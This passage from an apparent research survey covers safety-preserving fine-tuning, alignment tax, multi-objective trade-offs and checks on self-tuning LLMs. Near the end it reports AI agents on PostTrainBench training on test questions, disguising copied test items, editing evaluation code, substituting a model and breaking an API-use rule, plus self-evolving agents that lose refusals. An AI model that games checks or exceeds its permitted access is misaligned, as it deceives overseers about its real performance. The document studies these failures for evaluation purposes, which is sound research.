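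The constraint can preserve only as much safety as the reference model has. With Llama-3.1-8B, the extra safety training raised the rate of harmful responses from 55.3 to 78.6 percent, and the constrained model stayed near that level, at 79.4 percent after mathematics training. The method roughly doubles the time per training step and needs a separate set of safety examples.

### Protecting the directions behind refusals

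RefusalGuard protects a model's internal activations rather than its answers on a set of safety examples. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri first find the directions associated with refusal in several layers of the original model. They then freeze its weights and train small edits to its activations, a technique called representation fine-tuning. The training objective adds a penalty to the ordinary task loss:

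$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|P\,\delta\|^2$$

Here δ is the edit to an activation, and *P* keeps only the part along the refusal directions. If an edit is (3, 4) and the first coordinate is the refusal direction, the penalty is 9λ. The change of 4 in the other coordinate adds nothing to the penalty, so the model can use it to learn medicine.

The main tests trained models on a few harmful examples, but Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also tried harmless datasets. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the results in percent were:

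| Training data | Accuracy: LoRA | Accuracy: RefusalGuard | Harmful compliance: LoRA | Harmful compliance: RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.0 | 79.3 | 34–39 | 3.5–5.0 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 79.2 | 77.5 | 33–38 | 4.0–5.2 |
| General instructions (OpenOrca) | 82.7 | 80.4 | 34.5–39.5 | 4.8–5.5 |

A hospital that used RefusalGuard instead of LoRA would lose 1.7 points of medical accuracy but avoid most of the safety loss. Some of the difference could have come from the change of technique, since LoRA updates weights and RefusalGuard doesn't, but a further comparison suggests that RefusalGuard's penalty is mainly responsible. Representation fine-tuning without the penalty reached 41 percent harmful compliance. A moderate penalty reduced this to 12 percent and lowered the score on useful tasks only from 78.1 to 77.2. A penalty five times as strong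 reduced harmful compliance to 7 percent but lowered the useful score to 74.9.

The method reduced task performance more in the main tests. After training on the harmful examples, the Llama model complied with no more than 2 percent of harmful requests, but it scored 67.0 percent in mathematics, compared with 76.0 percent with LoRA. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri don't report how often the protected models declined harmless requests, so part of the apparent safety could be over-refusal. The method protects only directions tied to refusal, so it may not prevent the wider misconduct seen in emergent misalignment.

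### Patching a model afterwards

A hospital that downloads a medical model can't change how the model was trained. Han and Takahashi designed the Safety Direction Adapter for this situation. They run the official instruction-tuned model on several thousand harmful and harmless prompts and record its activations at the end of each prompt. In every layer, they subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a safety direction. The adapter strengthens the part of each layer's output that lies along this direction, by 20 percent in small models and 40 percent in large ones.

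Finding the directions takes one or two minutes on a single GPU for the small models. The same adapter fits every fine-tuned model from the same starting model, and the hospital can remove it at any time. The average changes, in points, were as follows, with positive numbers for improvements:

| Family | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
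| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

With the adapter, the small Llama models gained more on harmful requests than they had lost on average from fine-tuning. In the largest models, more over-refusal and weaker general ability slightly outweighed the benefits. Three of the eight small Llama models also did worse overall with the adapter, which the averages again don't show.

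The choice of harmless prompts may explain some of the over-refusal. The original set came from tests of over-refusal and general ability, so subtracting it could push a model away from answering those questions. Han and Takahashi replaced these prompts with everyday instructions for two models that had responded badly. The change in over-refusal went from −4.8 to +1.2 points in one model and from −4.2 to +4.5 in the other, though the second model's safety gain fell by 3 points.

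They also compared the adapter with two earlier patches on the small Llama models. RESTA, which adds a precomputed safety change to the weights, matched the adapter's overall gain. It improved the score on harmful requests by 5.9 points and slightly reduced over-refusal. SafetyLock, which adjusts activations while the model runs, improved the score on harmful requests by 5.8 points but did 13.8 points worse on over-refusal and 6.2 points worse on general ability.

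The prompts used to find the directions came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so the adapter may do less well on unfamiliar requests. Han and Takahashi didn't test it against attackers who adapt to the patched model, and they plan to control the release of the adapters because they could be misused. The adapter also doesn't repair the largest loss in most of these families, which is in general ability. The Llama-3.1-8B models had lost 13.4 points of general ability on average, and the adapter restored 1.6.

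## How alignment objectives compete in one training run

A hospital's model should answer medical questions correctly and follow the required template. It should also be helpful, honest and harmless, the three goals for AI assistants in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines these goals as helping users with their task, not fabricating information or misleading them, and not causing physical, psychological or social harm. The model should also not refuse a pharmacist who asks what dose of a drug is fatal. These objectives depend on the same weights, so a training run can improve performance on some while worsening it on others.

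### Conflicts between pairs of objectives

Harmlessness conflicts most directly with willingness to answer, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measured both in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They compared several kinds of safety training and tested each version on harmful requests and on harmless ones, many of which sound harmful:

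| Version of the model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests handled safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7 | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² without harmless training examples | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless training examples | 22.3 | 96.1 |

Only three of the six versions, SafeChain and the two SAVeR² models, are on the Pareto frontier. RealSafe-R1 is less safe than the SAVeR² model trained without harmless examples and also refuses more harmless requests. SafeChain is slightly safer than the starting model and refuses slightly fewer harmless requests. But among the three versions on the frontier, each safer version also refuses more harmless requests.

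Helpfulness and safety also conflicted in Plaut's agents, although most of their safety gains persisted through later helpfulness training. Across all training runs, models that gained more in safety lost more in helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77 percent of the variation. Training on both objectives at once did not avoid this trade-off, since the result fell on the same line.

The scoring doesn't force this trade-off. An agent that looks up the missing information and then acts usually earns full marks on both scores, which were almost uncorrelated in the training data. The combined run may have had too few examples, because it used only pairs of responses whose average scores differed by at least 2 on a scale of 0 to 3, and such pairs were rare.

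Instruction following can conflict with domain accuracy, as in the MeditronFO medical models, and with giving answers people prefer, as in the RL stages of Nemotron-Cascade 2. Honesty can conflict with accuracy if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0, so training favours guessing.

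Honesty can also improve along with helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, drawing on users' requests and hired raters' preferences. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

The training method affects the trade-off too. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) describes training a Qwen model to place less value on power. SFT and DPO produced different Pareto frontiers between progress on that goal and side effects on the model's other values.

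### The alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of capability from alignment training the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. A model that scores 60 before safety training and 55 afterwards has paid a tax of 5 points. A negative tax is an improvement.

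Early attempts to align language models harmed some of their other abilities and improved others. In 2021, Askell and colleagues found that a prompt demonstrating helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made small models worse at programming but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. They called these effects alignment taxes and alignment bonuses. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was worse than GPT-3 at some reading comprehension tests, at choosing plausible endings for short passages and at translating French into English. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on pre-training text, a form of replay, and raters liked the model's answers just as much.

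Much larger taxes appeared in reasoning models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from an instruction-tuned Qwen model. They trained it with SFT on 1,000 harmful questions for five passes, using one of two kinds of response. DirectRefusal pairs every question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning. The reasoning score is an average over competition mathematics, other mathematics and graduate-level science:

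| Model | Reasoning score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its reasoning score by 30.9 points, more than it had gained from reasoning training. The model may have learned to think only briefly about everything. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

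Their experiment doesn't establish that, because it used SFT on responses from other sources with no replay, which tends to cause forgetting whatever the training data is about. Another model, LIMO32B, got worse on both measures after training on SafeChain, which isn't a trade-off. It lost 8.1 points on the science questions, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. A third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point on the same questions. SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model, so it was probably closer to what this model would have written. But the safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7 to 42.1 percent.

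*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this explanation by rewriting safety data to match the style of the model being trained. Compared with ordinary SFT, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent with the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2 percent with another, while maintaining safety. Reasoning also declined more when the data differed more from the model's own output. At least part of the safety tax therefore seems to be ordinary forgetting.

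### When the tax nearly disappears

Sun and colleagues reduced the tax by using GRPO on a mixture of harmful requests, reasoning problems and harmless requests. To protect reasoning from the safety training, they also corrected the safety gradient whenever it conflicted with the reasoning gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab's chance constraint uses a similar correction to protect safety from the new task.

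The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average general ability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. For a 14-billion-parameter model, safety rose from 65.8 to 94.3 and general ability from 73.4 to 73.8. Sun and colleagues describe the tax as effectively eliminated, but the averages obscure a substantial drop in the smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.8 to 33.7.

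The gradient correction also seems to have had only a modest effect. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on a mathematics test and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on LiveCodeBench. Plain GRPO with a single safety reward lowered general ability by only 3.8 points, and SFT on STAR-1, a set of safety examples with reasoning, lowered it by 4.0, so a loss of 31 points is far from typical. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, sensibly concludes from the wider evidence that developers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

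### Weighted sums and floors

When objectives do conflict, the simplest way to combine them is to give each score $s_i$ a weight $w_i$ and maximise the total:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_i w_i\, s_i(\theta)$$

Sun and colleagues' safety reward is a sum of this kind, with four grades that each have a default weight of 1. The response is graded on assessing the request's safety, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and offering useful advice.

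A weighted sum can miss a good compromise. Suppose a hospital has trained three models:

| Model | Domain score | Safety score | Sum with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 62 | 70 | 78 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 78 | 70 | 62 |

Model B is on the Pareto frontier, since neither A nor C beats it on both scores, but no choice of weights selects it. If *w* is the weight on the domain score and 1 − *w* the weight on safety, A's total is 50 + 40*w* and C's is 90 − 40*w*. These totals add up to 140, so at least one is always 70 or more, while B's is always 65.

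If the hospital instead sets a floor, asking for the best domain score with a safety score of at least 60, it rules out A and prefers B to C. It could do better on average by sending three quarters of its requests to A and the rest to C, which would give average scores of 80 on the domain and 60 on safety. But most requests would then go to a model that fails to meet the floor. A hospital that wants every model it uses to meet the floor should choose B.

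### Constraints during training

A developer can also apply a limit during training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that a detailed answer to a dangerous question could rank high on one and low on the other. They trained a reward model *r* on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model *c* on the harmlessness judgements. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the aim is

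$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where *d* is the highest average cost the developer will accept. Training turns the limit into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big]$$

The multiplier changes as training proceeds. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that read images, gives the update as

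$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

Here $J_C$ is how far the average cost exceeds the limit, and α sets how quickly λ responds. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, an excess of 0.5 raises λ to 1.05, while a cost 0.5 below the limit lowers it to 0.95. The penalty grows while the model is too harmful and shrinks once it is safe enough. A fixed weight could stay too weak or too strong throughout the run.

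After three rounds of this training, human evaluators rated Alpaca-7B as more helpful and less harmful than before. It often gave harmful answers before the training, so it had plenty of room to improve on both measures.

For any fixed λ, the objective is still a weighted sum. In the example with three models and a safety floor of 60, the total is the domain score plus λ times the safety score's margin over 60. A has the highest total when λ is below 1 and C has the highest when λ is above 1, so no value selects B. This limitation matters less during training, because a policy can change gradually and mix different kinds of response. But an automated system choosing among finished models should apply the floor directly.

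Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, so it has the weakness that Entesari and Fazlyab's chance constraint was meant to avoid. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to meet the limit but found this hard to enforce with RL. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods with stronger constraints. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

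### Mixing the weights of several models

Instead of choosing a balance before training, a developer can train one model for each objective and combine them afterwards. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed this in *Rewarded Soups* (2023). The combined model is

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the model trained on objective *i*. With one accurate model and one safe model, a hospital could test 11 mixtures after only two training runs. Weighting the rewards during training would take 11 runs. The hospital could then discard every mixture that fell below its safety floor and keep the most accurate of the rest.

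As with averaging old and new weights, merging models can produce one that does worse than any of the originals, especially if their weights differ greatly. The evidence that merging reduces the alignment tax is stronger. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues compared several remedies for the loss of capabilities such as translation and reading comprehension during RLHF, and found that merging models worked best.

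### Structured Recipe Optimization

An automated tuning system also has to combine objectives, both when it decides what to try next and when it picks a final model. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses different rules for the two decisions.

In the SRO system, an agent first researches datasets and lists options for each domain's data sources, ways of generating more data, the proportion of each domain in the mixture, and the training settings. A language model then combines these options into several candidate recipes. Training all of them would take too long, so the system predicts their scores and trains one.

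The system predicts the score in each domain with a separate random forest of 24 small decision trees, fitted to the results of earlier trials. The average of the trees' outputs is the prediction, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. Separate forests can show that a recipe is likely to help mathematics and hurt science, which a single prediction of the average score would hide.

SRO then chooses the recipe with the highest expected hypervolume improvement:

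$$\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{m=1}^{S}\Big[\mathrm{HV}\big(\mathcal{P} \cup \{y^{(m)}(r)\}\big) - \mathrm{HV}(\mathcal{P})\Big]$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the current Pareto frontier, and each $y^{(m)}(r)$ is one of the 64 sets of possible scores that SRO draws from the forests for recipe *r*. With two objectives, the hypervolume HV is the area containing all score pairs that at least one existing model equals or beats. For models A and C, measured from zero, it is 90 × 50 + 50 × 40, or 6,500. Adding B increases it by 15 × 15, or 225, even though B is a compromise that no weighted sum would select.

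Liu and colleagues tested SRO on six benchmarks in three domains, with 20 hours on one GPU. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and Qwen3-1.7B as the base model, SRO averaged 41.1 percent, against 15.4 percent for the strongest baseline, AutoTrainess. About 60 percent of that gap comes from function calling, where SRO scored 93 percent and AutoTrainess scored zero. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and the same base model, SRO and AutoTrainess were almost level, at 45.3 and 45.1 percent. With the same agent and the larger Qwen3-4B, SRO had a clearer lead, at 53.8 percent against 40.8 percent for the best baseline.

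Choosing recipes by hypervolume helped. When Liu and colleagues chose them by the language model's own confidence instead, the average fell by 4.2 points on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one.

However, SRO picks its final model by a plain average of the three domain scores, with no minimum for any of them. The 45.3 percent model scored only 16.1 on GPQA, well below the 25 expected from guessing, while the AutoTrainess model scored 30.8. The SRO model had the higher average partly because it solved two of the 30 competition mathematics problems and AutoTrainess solved none. Those two problems added 1.1 points to its average, several times its lead over AutoTrainess. A rule that every score must at least match guessing would have excluded the SRO model.

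None of the six benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. They cover mathematics, programming, function calling, science and health advice, so SRO could not distinguish two recipes that differ only in their effect on refusals. A developer could add two objectives, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, each with its own forest. The final selection would still need a minimum safety score, because a high enough mathematics score could otherwise outweigh a loss of safety.

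### Who sets the weights and floors

The effect of equal weights depends on how easily each score moves. In SRO's run with GPT-5.4, function calling rose by 93 points and competition mathematics by 3.3, and a point on either counted the same. When SRO plans new trials, it rescales the scores using the gap between the base model and the official instruction-tuned one. On that scale, a point in competition mathematics is worth about 3.5 points in function calling for Qwen3-1.7B. The final average uses the original scores, so it weights gains differently from the planning stage.

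When human judgements provide the reward, the model also learns the judges' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and acknowledged that InstructGPT mostly reflected the preferences of those contractors and the researchers, rather than human values in general. A hospital that adapts such a model inherits these preferences and adds its own. Clinicians may want fewer refusals, while the people responsible for patient safety may want more caution.

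*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats this as a problem of dividing benefits and harms among people, and lists several possible floors. One requires that nobody be worse off than with a random model. Another limits each person's loss to a fixed share of the most they could have gained. The strictest makes the worst-off person as well off as possible before considering anyone else. Among the three example models, this last rule selects B, because its lower score is 65 and the lower score of each of the others is 50.

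The ratio of capability gain to alignment loss can't replace a minimum acceptable level of alignment. *SAHOO* (2026), which concerns AI systems that improve themselves over repeated cycles, divides the gain in capability by the accumulated loss of alignment. A gain of 2 points with a loss of 0.1 gives a ratio of 20, and a gain of 10 with a loss of 1 gives a ratio of 10. The first change is more efficient, but someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

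That decision can change which model a hospital uses. Sun and colleagues rank their models by the harmonic mean of safety and willingness to answer, which favours SAVeR² with harmless training examples. A hospital that wanted a model to refuse at most 10 percent of the harmless test requests would have to choose SafeChain, which handles about 41 percent of harmful requests unsafely. A hospital that required 98 percent safety would have to choose the version that refuses nearly half of the harmless requests. Askell and colleagues argue that whoever deploys a model must take responsibility for how they define alignment. For a hospital, that includes setting these limits before an automated search begins.

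## What self-tuning systems miss, and checks on each update

A hospital's limits on over-refusal or template errors have no effect if the automated system doesn't measure either problem, and most such systems measure only the target score. SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) is a simple example of the consequences, because the model being trained also writes its own training data.

### A model that writes its own training data

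Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built SEAL from two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of facts that follow from the passage. Fine-tuning on the self-edit with LoRA produces an updated model, which then has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop uses RL to teach the model to write better self-edits. In its basic form, the reward is

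$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the update improves performance on the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nothing else affects the reward, so a self-edit that taught the model the passage but made it worse at French would get the same score of 1 as a harmless one.

GRPO and PPO were unstable here, so Zweiger and colleagues used a simpler method. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits. The team trained on each one three times, kept the self-edit with the best average result, and fine-tuned the model to write more like the 50 winners. One round took 750 small training runs and about six hours on two H100 GPUs. After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B had these scores on 974 questions, in percent:

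| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own text, before RL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so SEAL and GPT-4.1 performed about equally on single passages. In another test, a 1-billion-parameter model chose its own learning rate, number of training passes and data transformations for visual puzzles. RL raised its success rate from 20 to 72.5 percent, but the test used only eight puzzles, which the team had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

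The single-passage scores come from a fresh copy of the model for each passage. When Zweiger and colleagues instead applied eight self-edits in sequence to the same model, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it never collapsed completely. The test covered only the passages, so it doesn't show what happened to the model's older abilities. They suggest changing the reward to penalise drops in performance on earlier tasks.

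Few studies directly measure forgetting in agent-run tuning. SEAL follows a fixed procedure and doesn't plan its own experiments, and PostTrainBench scores only the target benchmark. Atreja and colleagues measured a 43-point loss, but it came from indiscriminate retraining, the baseline for their agent. The main reason to expect forgetting in agents' runs is that agents rely on SFT, often in long sequences, and SFT causes forgetting when people run it.

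### Safety decline in self-training

Researchers have measured safety losses more often. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after they trained on tasks they had generated themselves, and safety scores fell in every one. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. The team also ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter base models, testing them every ten steps, and safety trended downward throughout. Base models have had little safety training to lose, so the decline in a different system, built on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, is more relevant to a hospital.

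SEAgent, which operates a computer, trains on harder tasks that it generates from its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same, and a check on the weights would miss the change. Shao and colleagues let an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and save a summary of the strategies that helped. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 percent of harmful programming requests, down from 99.4 percent, and the share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In a separate test with handwritten memories of past successes, a user told a medical agent they had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

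Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEABench* that before-and-after comparisons of this kind can't show that learning caused a particular failure, because agents vary from run to run. They tested personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. They compared each assistant with a copy that could not make such changes, and used a judge model to decide whether a failure came from an earlier change. The self-modifying assistants completed more tasks in all but one comparison, but they had safety failures in every comparison, while the copies had none.

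Das and colleagues revised each task up to five times, searching for cases where the self-modifying assistant failed and its twin stayed safe. The twins' perfect record is therefore partly a product of the search, and the results don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. They also found that the difference showed up in the assistants' written reasoning, and that monitoring this reasoning could prevent unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

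A self-training loop can target alignment. In Gatys and Cheng's *SIGMA* (2026), a model receives a written specification of how it should behave, invents difficult dilemmas that test the specification, and trains on them with SFT and RL. The model also grades its own answers. If it misunderstands part of the specification, the same error could affect the dilemmas, the answers and the grades, so someone else still has to test the result.

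### How agents cheated on PostTrainBench

A system that counts only the target score also rewards ways of raising it that involve no real improvement. In PostTrainBench, where each agent has ten hours to improve a base model on one benchmark, Rank and colleagues reported 23 contamination flags across five agents. A flag means that the AI judge found test material in the training data. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, received 12 of them in 84 runs, eight on HumanEval. The agents used four methods:

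| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Training directly on the test | MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times |
| Copying test questions into "synthetic" data | Opus 4.6 added a suffix to the function names and left the problems otherwise unchanged |
| Writing data to fit the evaluation | Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench marking criteria and wrote examples to match |
| Using a dataset that contains test material | Opus 4.6 loaded a public dataset with problems derived from HumanEval |

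Some of this could be accidental, because the BFCL test questions are in a subset labelled "train" on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often did not identify them as test questions. Renaming the functions is harder to explain as a mistake.

Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking, but their results only partly support it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and received no flags, while Kimi K2.5, a much weaker agent, broke the rules in the widest variety of ways. In the only case of model substitution, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen's official instruction-tuned model after its own training runs had failed, and it admitted this in a comment in its script.

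Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, broke a rule it had earlier acknowledged. The agents had an OpenAI API key and instructions to use it only for grading. About two and a half hours into a run, the agent noted that it could not use the API to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it used the API for that purpose. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the agent's context, the text still available to it. A key that worked only for grading would have prevented this even if the agent had forgotten the rule.

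The benchmark's audits became stricter over time. In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its score and another downloaded an instruction-tuned model. The researchers then wrote explicit rules and added the judge. The judge's instructions forbid any training data whose overlap with the test is unclear. The researchers got the 23 flags by applying this audit to a larger set of agents.

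The audit still has gaps. The judge's instructions cover training data and model substitution but don't mention the API. They also allow agents to view the test questions and run the test as often as they like, which makes it hard to tell legitimately studying errors from writing data to fit the test. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss some violations and wrongly flag some honest runs.

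### Testing each edit before accepting it

An acceptance check compares a proposed update with an earlier model and rejects the update if too much has been lost. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, added such a check to SEAL. Each self-edit produces a LoRA update *W*, and the system merges it into the model only if a measure of forgetting, *f*, is within a limit ε:

$$f(W) \le \epsilon$$

If the update exceeds the limit, the system searches for the largest factor α, between a set minimum and 1, for which *f*(α*W*) is acceptable. For example, if the full update lowers accuracy on earlier questions by 10 points and half of it lowers accuracy by 5, a 7-point limit allows somewhat more than half of the update. If even the minimum factor does too much damage, the system rejects the edit.

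Hoy and Celik compared three measures of forgetting, each with its own limit:

| Measure | Limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy on questions from earlier edits | 7 points | Abilities those questions don't test |
| Rise in bits per token | 0.08 | Wrong answers that the model gives confidently |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.7 bits per token | Behaviour the old model had and the new one has lost |

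The second measure is based on how surprising a model finds its own answers. For an answer of *T* tokens, it is

$$\text{bits} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

A rise of 0.08 means that the new model assigns its own tokens about 95 percent of the probability that the old model assigned to its own, since $2^{-0.08} \approx 0.95$. But a model that has collapsed to always giving the same wrong answer would easily pass this check, because it needs almost no bits.

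In 12 runs of eight edits each with Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy check produced the largest cumulative improvement, about 40 percent. The other two checks produced smaller gains, although the models drifted by similar amounts under all three. Output divergence also did not reliably indicate forgetting in some of the RL experiments.

The main results compare the three checks only with one another, not with unchecked SEAL, so they don't show how much forgetting any check prevented. Hoy and Celik also evaluated each check twice and report the better result, which probably makes all three look somewhat better than they are.

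How strict the accuracy limit is also depends heavily on the number of questions. SEAL's test set has about five questions per passage. If the STABLE runs were similar, the check on the second edit used only five earlier questions, and one extra wrong answer would have lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. By the eighth edit, the check would have used 35 questions, and the same limit would have allowed a net loss of two.

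### How many questions a check needs

If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with 80 percent accuracy on a 500-question test, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500}$, or 1.8 percentage points. The model would usually score between 76.5 and 83.5 percent, so the test could not reliably detect a one-point loss.

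Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one is more precise. Suppose the new model loses *b* answers that the old one had right and gains *c* that the old one had wrong. The net loss is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Two updates with the same net loss on 500 questions can then provide very different evidence:

| Answers lost | Answers gained | Net loss (points) | Standard error (points) | Probability of a loss this large by chance |
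|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 5% |
| 60 | 50 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 20% |

Detecting a small loss still requires a large test. If 6 percent of the answers change, as in the first row, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate needs about 3,700 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one-point loss.

A check that rejects only statistically clear losses has a serious flaw, which is that a smaller test passes more bad updates. The hospital can avoid this by accepting an update only when the data rule out a loss larger than its tolerance:

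$$\frac{b-c}{n} + 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n} \le \text{tolerance}$$

The left side is an upper limit on the true loss, with 95 percent confidence. If an update loses 15 answers out of 500 and gains 15, the limit is 1.8 points, which is within a tolerance of 2, so the update passes. The update that lost 20 and gained 10 has a limit of 3.8 points and fails. With only 50 questions, an update that loses one answer and gains one has a limit of 4.7 points and fails. The hospital would have to run a larger test to approve it.

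Pioneer Agent allows an update to break at most two answers. Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed number because a percentage would allow more broken answers on a larger test, and they think even one systematic failure in a deployed model deserves investigation. But a fixed limit is stricter on larger tests. An update that breaks 5 percent of answers would pass a 50-question test 54 percent of the time, while one that breaks only 1 percent would pass a 500-question test 12 percent of the time.

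A test of 100 requests can miss rare but serious failures. If a model complies with none of 100 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be 3 percent, because a model with that rate would refuse all 100 about 5 percent of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$).

A hospital will want separate tests for refusals, harmless requests, instruction following, general knowledge and much else, which creates another problem. If an update has done no harm and each of 20 independent tests has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is

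$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Staff who see false alarms on most updates may start to ignore them. Cutting each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25 percent lowers the overall rate to about 5 percent, but makes real losses harder to detect. Repeating any failed test on new questions, and rejecting the update only if it fails again, reduces false alarms by the same amount. It also lets more damaged updates pass, because if each test detects a certain loss 80 percent of the time, both tests will detect it only 64 percent of the time.

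### A fixed reference

Small losses also add up. Suppose the hospital updates its model 20 times, each update costs one point of general ability, and the check allows a loss of two points:

| Update | Loss since the previous model | Loss since the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

All 20 updates pass a check against the previous model, but the third fails a check against the starting model if the test is large enough to measure the loss accurately. Even a 500-question test would clearly show a 20-point loss, although it could not reliably detect the loss from any single update.

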